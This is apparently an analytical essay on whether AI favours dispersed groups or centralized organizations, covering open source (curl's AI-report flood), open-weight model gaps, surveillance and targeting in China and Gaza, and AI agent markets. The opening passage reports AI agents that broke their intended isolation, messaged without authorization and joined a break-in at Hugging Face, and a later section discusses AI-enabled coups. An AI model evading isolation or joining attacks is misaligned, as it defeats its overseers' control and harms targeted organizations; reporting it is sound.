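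METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages without authorization, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Imas and colleagues add that the agents shared false beliefs about how the test would be graded. An owner who wants a perfectly united staff needs agents that cooperate when asked and stop when told. No experiment has yet shown that agents that do one will reliably do the other.

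### How far agents are from a frictionless staff

Patel's imagined company depends on copies that can share everything they learn. Today's agents learn about each other's work mostly through messages and shared files, which leave things out. They also need other agents to check their work for fabrications.

Groups of AI agents are also still short of the coordination threshold that Imas and colleagues describe. In Dochkina's largest test, four times as many agents produced an answer of about the same quality, so output per agent fell by about three-quarters. This measure is harsh because she gave the larger groups no more work. A fairer test would give 256 agents four times as much work as 64 and see whether they finish it in less time. The Bun port suggests many agents can be productive at once if the work divides well, but nobody has published a comparison with fewer agents on the same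 port.

An AI-staffed organization could still outperform a human one even if its agents coordinate imperfectly. These experiments compare teams of agents with single agents or other teams, not with groups of people, who also forget instructions and ignore their colleagues. A team that needs six times as many tokens as one agent may still be cheaper and faster than a human department.

For now, an AI-staffed organization would probably be strongest at work that is easy to divide and check, which is also where volunteers do best. Its advantage there would come more from speed and numbers than from better coordination. Its advantage would be smaller in long projects whose parts depend on one another, unless a single agent can handle the whole project.

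A single owner may still coordinate agents more easily than many separate owners. The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace and a central program that directed them. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of the same failures, such as not asking for clarification or departing from the assigned task, become worse when agents serve different people and keep private information. New problems also appear, such as an agent never discovering that somebody else's agent could do what it needs.

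## Open source when code is cheap and computing power is scarce

Open projects can use AI agents too, but AI changes two conditions that helped volunteers compete with companies. First, contributions used to take effort to write, which limited the number of careless ones, but AI has made code easy to write. Second, contributors could afford the tools, because a programmer with an ordinary computer could work on the same code as a large company's staff. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than any volunteer owns.

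### When checking takes longer than writing

AI-written code can pile up just as AI-written Wikipedia articles can. Suppose a project receives 20 submissions a week and its maintainer can check 25. If AI raises submissions to 100 a week, the backlog grows by 75 a week.

The project may even end up with fewer improvements. Suppose 15% of submissions are worth accepting, but the maintainer has to check each one to find out. Before AI, she checked all 20 submissions each week and found three good ones. Now 100 arrive, 15 of them good, but she checks only 25 and finds 3.75 good ones on average. If quality also falls, so that only 5% are worth accepting, five good ones arrive and she finds an average of 1.25. The project then accepts less than half as much good work as before, even though it receives more.

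AI can also help her check, but she would have to work four times as fast to keep up. In an experiment that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks in their own projects when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up in February 2026 estimated that newer tools made the same developers 18% faster, but the margin of error included no effect. Models have improved since, and neither experiment specifically tested reviewing strangers' code.

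### What happened to curl

Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost 30 years, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. During 2025, many people tried to earn these rewards by submitting AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

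Stenberg first made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it, according to LWN. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some of them publicly, which helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, real vulnerabilities made up 15–16% of them, about the same share as before the flood of AI-written reports, and many others described ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter now used AI, and reports arrived about twice as often as in 2025. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects told him they had seen the same trend.

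Accurate reports take up even more of the maintainers' time. Maintainers can close a false report once they see it is false, but a real flaw needs a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a public advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day by May and that he spent almost all his working days on them. In his weekly email of 5 June, he apologized for not merging more of the code other contributors had submitted. The reports had left him too little time to review it.

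The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Its maintainers rested and caught up on other people's code. They feared a flood of reports in August, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week, one of which described a new vulnerability. He had counted the same numbers in one week in April. By October, though, all the key maintainers felt overloaded again, and on the 26th the project began requiring people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them.

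More money would help, but curl suffers from the free riding that Olson described. Stenberg kept supporting paying customers during July, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but he reports that none did. Apple has shipped curl with its computers for 25 years and has never sponsored it. Unlike Intel, which needs Linux to work with its processors, most companies that use curl already have what they need and can wait for somebody else to pay.

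### What AI finds

The flood of reports has mostly been good for users. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's maintainers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release in June, including one from March 2001. In October they fixed 22 more. An Anthropic employee found the worst of these with the company's OSS Scanner. The flaw could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it.

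AI companies tend to overstate how serious their findings are. Anthropic's Mythos model searched curl's 178,000 lines in May and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that three were known issues that curl's documentation already described, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a vulnerability. In November the OSS Scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, and the maintainers reached these verdicts:

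| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

41 of the 45 identified a real problem, a big improvement on the invented flaws of 2025. But no user had ever run into most of these problems, and the suggested patches usually needed more work. Stenberg thinks curl may leave the programme if the scanner keeps finding such trivial flaws.

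Whether the flood of reports is temporary depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose a program contains 1,000 old flaws, its developers add two new ones a week, and people using AI find 20 a week. The backlog runs out in 1,000/18, or about 56 weeks, and reports then fall to two a week. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic among servers, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that his project was clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and would probably need fewer emergency releases afterwards. Mozilla, which fixed 271 defects in Firefox after a scan by Mythos, also argued that defects are finite. But better models may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so the backlog may be larger than it looks.

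Attackers can use the same tools, and openness helps them. Firefox's developers publish each security fix in the source code before users receive the update. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had an open-weight model turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). Curl's developers take a similar risk by handling minor flaws in public, which Stenberg accepts because his team can't cope otherwise.

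### Fewer strangers

Some projects have started to refuse code from outsiders. In January 2026 the company behind tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing all outside code submissions. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, argued that a project gains little from strangers' code once writing code is the easy part. He still wanted their bug reports and ideas, which draw on their local knowledge as users.

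A month later Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept work only from people a trusted member has approved. Rebel groups recruit in much the same way, through personal recommendations. Vouching keeps out people who paste in an AI's output without reading it, but it would probably not have stopped the newcomer who spent two years earning trust at xz Utils. It also makes joining harder for honest newcomers, because few of the many people who contribute a single patch to Linux would have an existing member to recommend them.

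AI may also reduce the number of people who get to know a project. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model in which programmers let AI choose and combine open-source packages. This makes the packages more useful, but the programmers no longer read the documentation, report bugs or buy anything from the maintainers. If maintainers earn money only through such contact, the model predicts fewer and worse open packages, and everyone can end up worse off despite faster coding.

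The company behind Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages, fits this prediction. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, had just laid off three-quarters of the company's engineers. He said that more people used Tailwind than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

People also seem to ask one another fewer questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where fewer people could use ChatGPT. None of this evidence measures how many people contribute code. The model also applies poorly to Linux, whose developers mostly work for companies that need it themselves.

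### How far behind open-weight models are

Contributors who rely on AI depend on whoever supplies it, unless they can run a good model themselves. Open-weight models could make this possible if they are good enough, because anyone can download their parameters and nobody can take a downloaded copy away.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch combined many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it found the last date on which no model was significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the analysis. When Epoch required the model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

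The real gap may well be larger. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks than closed-model developers do, and AI companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found almost twice as large a gap on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of that difference could come from hosting companies that run open models badly.

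In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models four months older. The researchers also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. They estimated that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

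The simulated network had no defenders, and AISI is less confident in that comparison because it used few such networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. The results don't show whether those models will match the large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, using a newer open-weight model and different tests.

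A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult benchmarks, a level a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model had already reached 60. This lag probably matters little to someone correcting encyclopedia articles, but it matters more to someone defending a computer network against a better model. A weaker model can still help with that defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

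### Who builds the next model

Companies, not volunteers, trained these models. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, while OpenAI and Google have released smaller ones. The GLM series began in a research group at Tsinghua University, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, but Z.ai now develops it.

These companies decide model by model what to publish. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen3-Max only through its own service. Meta, which had published its Llama models, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. If a company stopped publishing, users could keep the models they had downloaded and adapt them with some further training. But they would fall behind, much as dissenters would if they forked Linux without enough maintainers.

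A large population may own enough computing power to train its own model. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. A gaming graphics card that performed 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need about 1,800 years to do that many, but a million such cards would need about 16 hours if they could work together perfectly.

Volunteers can't train a large model together on home computers by ordinary methods, because the computers would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending all of it once over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second takes 3.2 hours, and ordinary training requires an exchange after each of many thousands of steps.

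In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers developed a partial solution called DiLoCo. Each group of computers trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests on small models, eight groups did as well as computers that exchanged results at every step, while communicating 500 times less. Later projects also compress the data they send.

In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project used such methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It called this the largest run of its kind. The training took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, by the common estimate of six per parameter per token.

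| Model | Calculations used in training | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 12 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 times |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 1,000 times |

Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be very far off to close this gap. The Covenant run used about 160 advanced Nvidia chips at a time, eight from each of about 20 participants. xAI said it used a cluster of 200,000 chips for Grok 4, and companies have built larger data centres since. The Covenant model was roughly as good as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

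Anyone could join the run, but eight such chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the participants were not typical hobbyists. They received cryptocurrency for their work. The project had to test each participant's updates before adding them to the model, because careless or malicious updates could have damaged it.

### Running many copies

Someone who has a good model also needs computing power to run it. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on a gaming graphics card have matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The strongest open-weight models are too big for such a card, but people can rent time on larger machines. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models.

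At $46 an attempt, a volunteer with $1,000 can make 21 attempts at a difficult problem, while a company with $10 million can make about 217,000 with the same model. The difference matters most when attempts are easy to check, as in a search for security flaws or a port like Bun's, because then one success among thousands of attempts is enough.

Ten thousand volunteers with $1,000 each could pay for as many attempts as the company, but they would waste much of the money if they all tried the same things. To match the $100 billion a year that Patel imagines Google spending on its central AI, 100 million people would each have to contribute $1,000 a year and agree on what to run.

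## Rebels facing AI surveillance and autonomous weapons

Guerrillas have often survived because soldiers could not tell them from civilians, because people the government relied on refused to fight, and because the public grew tired of casualties. AI could weaken all three protections. As of mid-November 2026, no rebels were known to have fought a fully AI-staffed government, so the evidence comes from states that have automated parts of their police forces and armies.

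### Facial recognition and unrest in China

A government with enough cameras depends less on civilians' tips, because a camera records whoever walks past. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such technology reduces unrest in China. It combines data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with data on about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

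Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the months after unrest. The places that bought the most therefore also had the most unrest, so simply comparing places with and without the technology would mislead. The researchers instead used the weather, which the police can't control. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a given prefecture join in. The researchers checked whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

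Weather that favors unrest had a weaker effect where security agencies had bought more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies) in such weather went with a rise of 0.92 standard deviations in unrest. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced this to 0.69, about a quarter less. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by more than half, although cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security agencies also made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that well-run places simply have more technology and less unrest.

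The margin of error around the estimate of a quarter runs from almost nothing to about a half. Police also chose how much technology to buy, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and none of the data measures how well the technology works against armed groups in hiding. Beraja and colleagues themselves don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

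The technology is also spreading. Companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning security contracts in places with recent unrest. The data end in 2020, before language models could search huge numbers of messages and recordings.

Searching a whole population for a few rebels can still produce many mistakes. Suppose a region of a million people contains 10,000 rebels, and a program flags 90% of the rebels but also 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 rebels and 9,900 other people. An army that treated everyone flagged as an enemy would be wrong about more than half of them.

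### More targets in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is probably the best-documented case of AI-assisted targeting, although many details come from anonymous sources. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to suggest buildings and other sites to attack. Another system, Lavender, scored how likely people were to belong to a militant group.

A former IDF chief of staff said that analysts used to find about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel, the IDF's AI targeting system, produced 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Less than four weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

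Systems that find more targets do not necessarily identify them more accurately. The Post's sources said an internal audit had found one language program less accurate than a human officer. They also said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm Lavender's predictions, but reduced this to one when the war began. Some soldiers, they said, attacked people without any confirmation. The magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people and was about 90% accurate, claims that Fortune (2024) could not verify. If both figures are right, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

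The IDF (2024) denies that its systems select targets. It describes Lavender as a database, not a list of people to attack, and says that a human analyst identifies every target, a commander approves every strike, and the tools reduce mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders can't fully check the reports without access to the systems. Even if an analyst reviews every suggestion, having many suggestions may leave less time for each. The Post's sources said reviews took between three minutes and five hours.

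The army may also have lost some of its local knowledge. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, cut Arabic specialists while engineers and other technical staff grew to 60% of its employees. Its software handled slang badly and could not tell ordinary talk about watermelons from Hamas's use of the word as code for a bomb. Two former senior commanders partly blame the focus on AI for the failure to anticipate Hamas's attack on 7 October. An experienced analyst had discovered Hamas's plans but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Lyall and Wilson made a similar argument about armoured vehicles, which gave armies more firepower but less contact with the people around them.

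More targets also did not bring quick political success. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that in May 2025 Israeli military intelligence listed 47,653 active members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and believed it had killed about 8,900 of them. The 83% figure comes from comparing those 8,900 deaths with the overall death toll, which was then about 53,000. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war.

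The IDF disputes these figures, and the database left out fighters who could not be identified by name. Israeli leaders had claimed about 20,000 militants killed, which would be more than Hamas recruited. Israel also killed most of the group's senior commanders. But when a ceasefire began in October 2025, after two years of war, Hamas's armed men still controlled part of Gaza. Nobody can separate the effect of AI from the effects of the bombing and the ground invasion, so we can't tell from the war whether AI helped or hurt Israel's political aims.

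### Replacing soldiers and officials

Rulers need people to carry out their orders, and those people may stop obeying. In December 2024 Syria's government, which had survived more than 13 years of civil war, fell to a rebel offensive in less than two weeks, largely because its soldiers abandoned their positions.

Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power. If AI systems could do all those jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize or keep power without anyone else's cooperation. Strikes would no longer work, because AI could replace the strikers, and the ruler could eventually discard even loyal supporters.

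The three researchers focus mainly on coups by heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, which they think could happen even in established democracies. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. A small group might have exclusive access to such systems, or secretly build loyalty to itself into them before the government adopted them.

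A ruler might be able to prevent a mutiny by replacing only part of the army with machines. Suppose ten army units guard a capital. One will refuse to fire on protesters whatever the others do, another will refuse if at least one unit has refused, another if at least two have, and so on, so all ten end up refusing. If the ruler replaces just the first unit with obedient machines, nobody refuses, because each of the other nine would refuse only after another unit had.

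Technology has already begun to replace some security personnel. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people a year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Weapons are also becoming more autonomous. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years before the article appeared, probably the first in which autonomous drones killed people. A swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine. AI identified the targets, but people chose the area and launched the drones.

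British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Dropping it would remove one person who could refuse to attack, but an army would still need commanders, mechanics and supply staff.

A ruler who replaces soldiers with copies of one AI also risks all the copies turning on him at once. AI could even make refusal more reliable. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build systems that won't help with a coup, and such systems would not give in to threats as a conscript might. But a ruler who controls the training could remove the refusals.

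States may also come to depend on AI suppliers instead of soldiers. An Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the October 7 attack. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had stored Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. By then, the unit had reportedly moved the recordings. A state that runs open-weight models in its own data centres would be harder to cut off, though it would still need chips, electricity and engineers.

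The people a ruler wants to replace could also resist while they still hold most of the weapons and run the ministries. But they may not recognize the danger in time, because each step toward replacing them can look like an ordinary response to a foreign rival's new weapons.

### Fewer casualties and longer wars

Unmanned forces could let a state fight for longer. In the earlier example of Mack's argument, the state gives up after four years because it loses 5 a year fighting for a victory worth 20 to it. Suppose soldiers' lives account for 3 of that 5 and money for the other 2. If machines did all the fighting at no extra cost, the state would last 20/2 = 10 years, the same as the rebels. If the machines cost another 1 a year, the state would last less than seven years, and the rebels would still win.

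The American war in Afghanistan suggests that low casualties help a state keep fighting, but that it may still give up. Fewer than 25 American soldiers died there each year from 2015 to 2020. This probably helped the United States stay for two decades, but it still agreed to leave in 2020, after spending huge sums with little prospect of victory.

Shooting down cheap drones can make a war expensive even for an army that loses hardly any soldiers. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drones cost about $35,000 each, while the American missiles that shoot drones down cost $4 million to $12 million, according to The Week's *A killer robot revolution*. Even the cheapest of these missiles costs as much as 114 drones. Iran is a state, but rebels with a similar supply of drones could impose similar costs.

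Foreign governments may object to civilian deaths even if the attacker loses nobody. In August 2025 Germany, one of Israel's main arms suppliers, stopped approving exports of weapons for use in Gaza after Israel decided to take over Gaza City. Germany lifted the restriction that November. Such pressure matters most to a state that needs foreign weapons or trade and has no powerful ally.

Lower casualties would also make less difference in a civil war than in a distant occupation, because leaders fighting for their own survival may already accept heavy losses among their soldiers. Machines might still help such leaders by making conscription unnecessary, since conscription gives many families a reason to oppose the war. But a ruler who destroys his own cities and tax base still weakens himself, even if machines do the fighting.

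### Cheap drones

Weaker sides can use unmanned weapons too. Ukraine has used drones, some of which cost a few hundred dollars, to fight Russia's larger army to a deadlock. The Week reports that drones cause up to 90% of Russian casualties and that hundreds of Ukrainian manufacturers produce them.

Ukraine's success with drones depended on its government, though, so it isn't a victory for a dispersed group. Volunteers bought or assembled many of the early small drones, but the government has since become the main buyer. It planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 for more than $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each. Taxes and foreign allies helped pay for them, and manufacturers relied heavily on motors, batteries and other parts from China. Small producers could try many designs quickly because the state provided a huge market for the ones that worked. Military units can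 also use their local knowledge to choose some of their drones through a state-run online marketplace, and the government pays for them.

Insurgents are a closer test. In June 2025 Tuareg rebels in Mali used drones guided through fibre-optic cables against a convoy of Malian and Russian troops, a little over a year after such drones first appeared in Ukraine. Dnes.bg's *Украйна не е единствената бойна организация, която оформя автономна война*, a Bulgarian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, reports that armed groups in more than a dozen African countries have begun using drones in the past four years. Allen's *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage.

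Drones have also helped governments. At least 37 African armies acquired them over the past decade, according to Dnes.bg. In 2020 Turkish drones helped the government in Tripoli repel a rival Libyan army. In Ethiopia, drones helped the government drive back Tigrayan forces that had come within 65 miles of the capital in late 2021. In both wars, the attackers had concentrated their forces in the open. Drones may be less effective against rebels who stay scattered, but staying scattered also makes it harder to capture a capital.

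Drone attacks in conflicts worldwide rose from an estimated 4,525 in 2023 to 19,704 in 2024, according to figures cited in *Drones, AI 'removing humans from the battlefield'* (Mawson, 2026). These figures include attacks by both states and rebels, so they don't show which side benefits more.

An early advantage can also disappear. Rebels in Myanmar, many of whom took up arms after the 2021 coup, used modified commercial drones effectively before the army did so on a large scale. The army then acquired many drones of its own, largely from China, and recaptured several towns in 2025. Conscription and Chinese pressure on some rebel groups also contributed to the army's recovery.

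AI could help rebels use the drones they have. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. Rebels could copy such software almost for free, but they would still need a supply of motors and batteries. RAND found that governments usually won when they cut off rebels' supplies, and rebels who depend on imported parts would remain vulnerable to such a cutoff.

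## Whether AI lowers coordination costs for dispersed people too

For most dispersed groups, which never face an army, the difficulty is finding the right people, agreeing on terms and checking one another's work. AI may make all of this much easier.

Suppose 300 families in 20 countries have children with the same rare disease and want to pay for a trial of an old drug. Today they would probably need a charity or a drug company to organize it. With AI agents, they could find one another, translate medical records, ask every suitable laboratory for a price, draft the contracts and compare invoices with the work done. The families would still need doctors, official approval and money, but they might not need a permanent organization with its own staff.

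*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives the economic argument behind such hopes. AI agents may soon do very cheaply the searching, negotiating and contracting that Coase thought made markets costly to use. Companies could then buy from outsiders what they now produce themselves, and individuals could attempt things that used to be too much trouble.

Individuals may gain more from AI agents than large companies do in some dealings, because companies already employ specialists. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who sell homes every week. An agent that has learned from millions of sales could remove much of that disadvantage. An agent could also start negotiating for a summer rental more than a year ahead and talk to many owners at once, because its time costs little.

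Agents might help groups divide up work without a manager. Deferred acceptance, a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, could match volunteers with projects. Each volunteer applies to their favourite project. Each project provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until every volunteer has a place or has run out of projects to apply to. No volunteer and project would then both prefer each other to their final matches. Few markets use the method because people would have to rank long lists of options. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to work out the rankings from a plain description of what someone wants. Somebody would still have to define the projects, and the dull ones might get no applicants.

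So far, the evidence comes mostly from single tasks. Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which AI help with job applications raised hiring rates, and a study in which candidates did better when interviewed by an AI than by a person. Neither shows that people can manage without large organizations. Large differences in what sellers charged for the same product remained after the arrival of the internet, though many economists had expected it to nearly eliminate them.

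An agent also needs accurate information about what its owner wants. A home seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, light, the commute and dozens of other things. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search for partners on people's behalf. In this model, if enough qualities matter, a person does better meeting two candidates in person than relying on stand-ins with even small errors to search an unlimited number.

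### Cheaper for both sides

A general fall in coordination costs also helps the unified organization. In the earlier comparison, a thousand people needed 499,500 links to connect in pairs, or 1,000 to connect through a centre. If each link costs $1 to maintain and AI cuts that to one cent, the total falls from $499,500 to $4,995 for the pairs and from $1,000 to $10 for the centre.

| | Before AI | With AI |
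|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people dealing in pairs | $499,500 | $4,995 |
| 1,000 people dealing with a centre | $1,000 | $10 |

The ratio is 499.5 to 1 in both columns. The fall in coordination costs can still matter a great deal to the dispersed group, because coordination is only part of a project's cost. If the rest of the work costs each side $100,000, the dispersed group's total drops from almost six times the organization's total to about 5% above it.

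But cheaper links also let both groups grow, and the centralized organization can grow more. For the original $499,500, the group that deals in pairs can expand from 1,000 people to almost 10,000. For its original $1,000, the organization can expand from 1,000 people to 100,000, because its links grow only in proportion to its members.

Real groups need far fewer links than this. They can also change the ratio by using a shared standard or an intermediary instead of dealing in pairs. If all 1,000 people post their offers in one place in the same format, they need no more links than the organization does. Linux developers do something similar with patches and mailing lists.

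### Costs that grow with tasks

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, base their case for smaller firms on standard protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging requests and results. They argue that in older software systems, each new component might need a custom connection to every other one, so costs grew with the number of links. If AI agents all use one protocol, each new agent needs only one connection, and the remaining costs grow mainly with the number of tasks.

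In their "headless firm", a personal AI interface turns a customer's request into instructions, a thin layer of shared rules passes these on, and competing specialist agents do the work. The model divides the cost of coordination into maintaining connections, checking results and general oversight. It assumes that oversight costs the same per task with or without a protocol, so the outcome depends on the other two. For a task that involves k specialists, checking costs

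b × k^γ + d × q × k²

The first term is the cost of checking each specialist's work. If γ is below 1, this cost grows more slowly than k, because people can reuse the same tests. The second term is the cost of checking that the parts fit together. In it, q is the share of specialists whose work depends on one another's. b and d set the price of each kind of check. The table uses invented values, with b and d both $1 and γ at 0.5.

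| Specialists on the task (k) | Cost if no parts depend on one another (q = 0) | Cost if a tenth do (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.00 | $3.60 |
| 16 | $4.00 | $29.60 |
| 64 | $8.00 | $417.60 |

Large tasks take a great deal of work to check if their parts depend on one another even slightly, and the protocol doesn't reduce that work. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect their headless firm to work where few parts depend on one another and mistakes are easy to undo. They exclude a bank's central ledger and safety-critical control systems. Wikipedia fits these conditions well, while the Linux kernel fits them less well and needs its hierarchy of maintainers.

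The model also assumes that the protocol stays compatible with older agents as it changes, and that knowledge of how the work is done is recorded in a form software can read. In most companies, much of that knowledge exists only in people's memories and habits. It is the kind of local knowledge Hayek described.

Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that AI also makes management inside a large company cheaper. They still expect smaller firms in fields such as law, medicine and software, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, because an outside specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. That argument is weaker against an AI-staffed organization, which can train one AI and spread the cost over a million copies.

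Klein and Wieczorek make two testable predictions. Connecting a new specialist should take about the same effort however many there already are, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly level as their number grows. They report that developers can often connect a new tool through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for AI agents, with about the same small effort each time. They also report that developers can replace one specialist agent with another without changing what the user sees. They call this evidence anecdotal. Both observations are about connections, but the model's conclusion depends mostly on how much effort checking takes. Klein and Wieczorek also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

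### Different aims and free riding

People who can communicate easily may still want different things. The 300 families may disagree about which drug to test first, and their agents could make a compromise harder. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can choose how stubborn their agents are. Suppose two groups of families would gain $100,000 between them by sharing a laboratory. If each tells its agent to accept no less than $60,000 of the gain, the agents never reach a deal and neither group gains anything.

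Contracts that are easy to negotiate might do more to reduce free riding. In the earlier example of Olson's argument, each of a hundred members leaves the work to others because doing his share costs him $50 and brings him only $10. But AI agents could negotiate an agreement under which each member works only if all the others do. Each would then give up $50 and get $1,000, $10 from each member's work, so signing would be worthwhile.

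But one refusal ruins the agreement, so someone may hold out for extra payment. If the agreement needs only 90 signatures instead, ten people can get $900 each without working, and everyone would like to be one of the ten.

AI agents may have an advantage over people here because they may be able to read one another's code. Hadfield and Koh describe work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. A program can be written to cooperate only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But people can't inspect the code this way if their agents run on a company's secret model.

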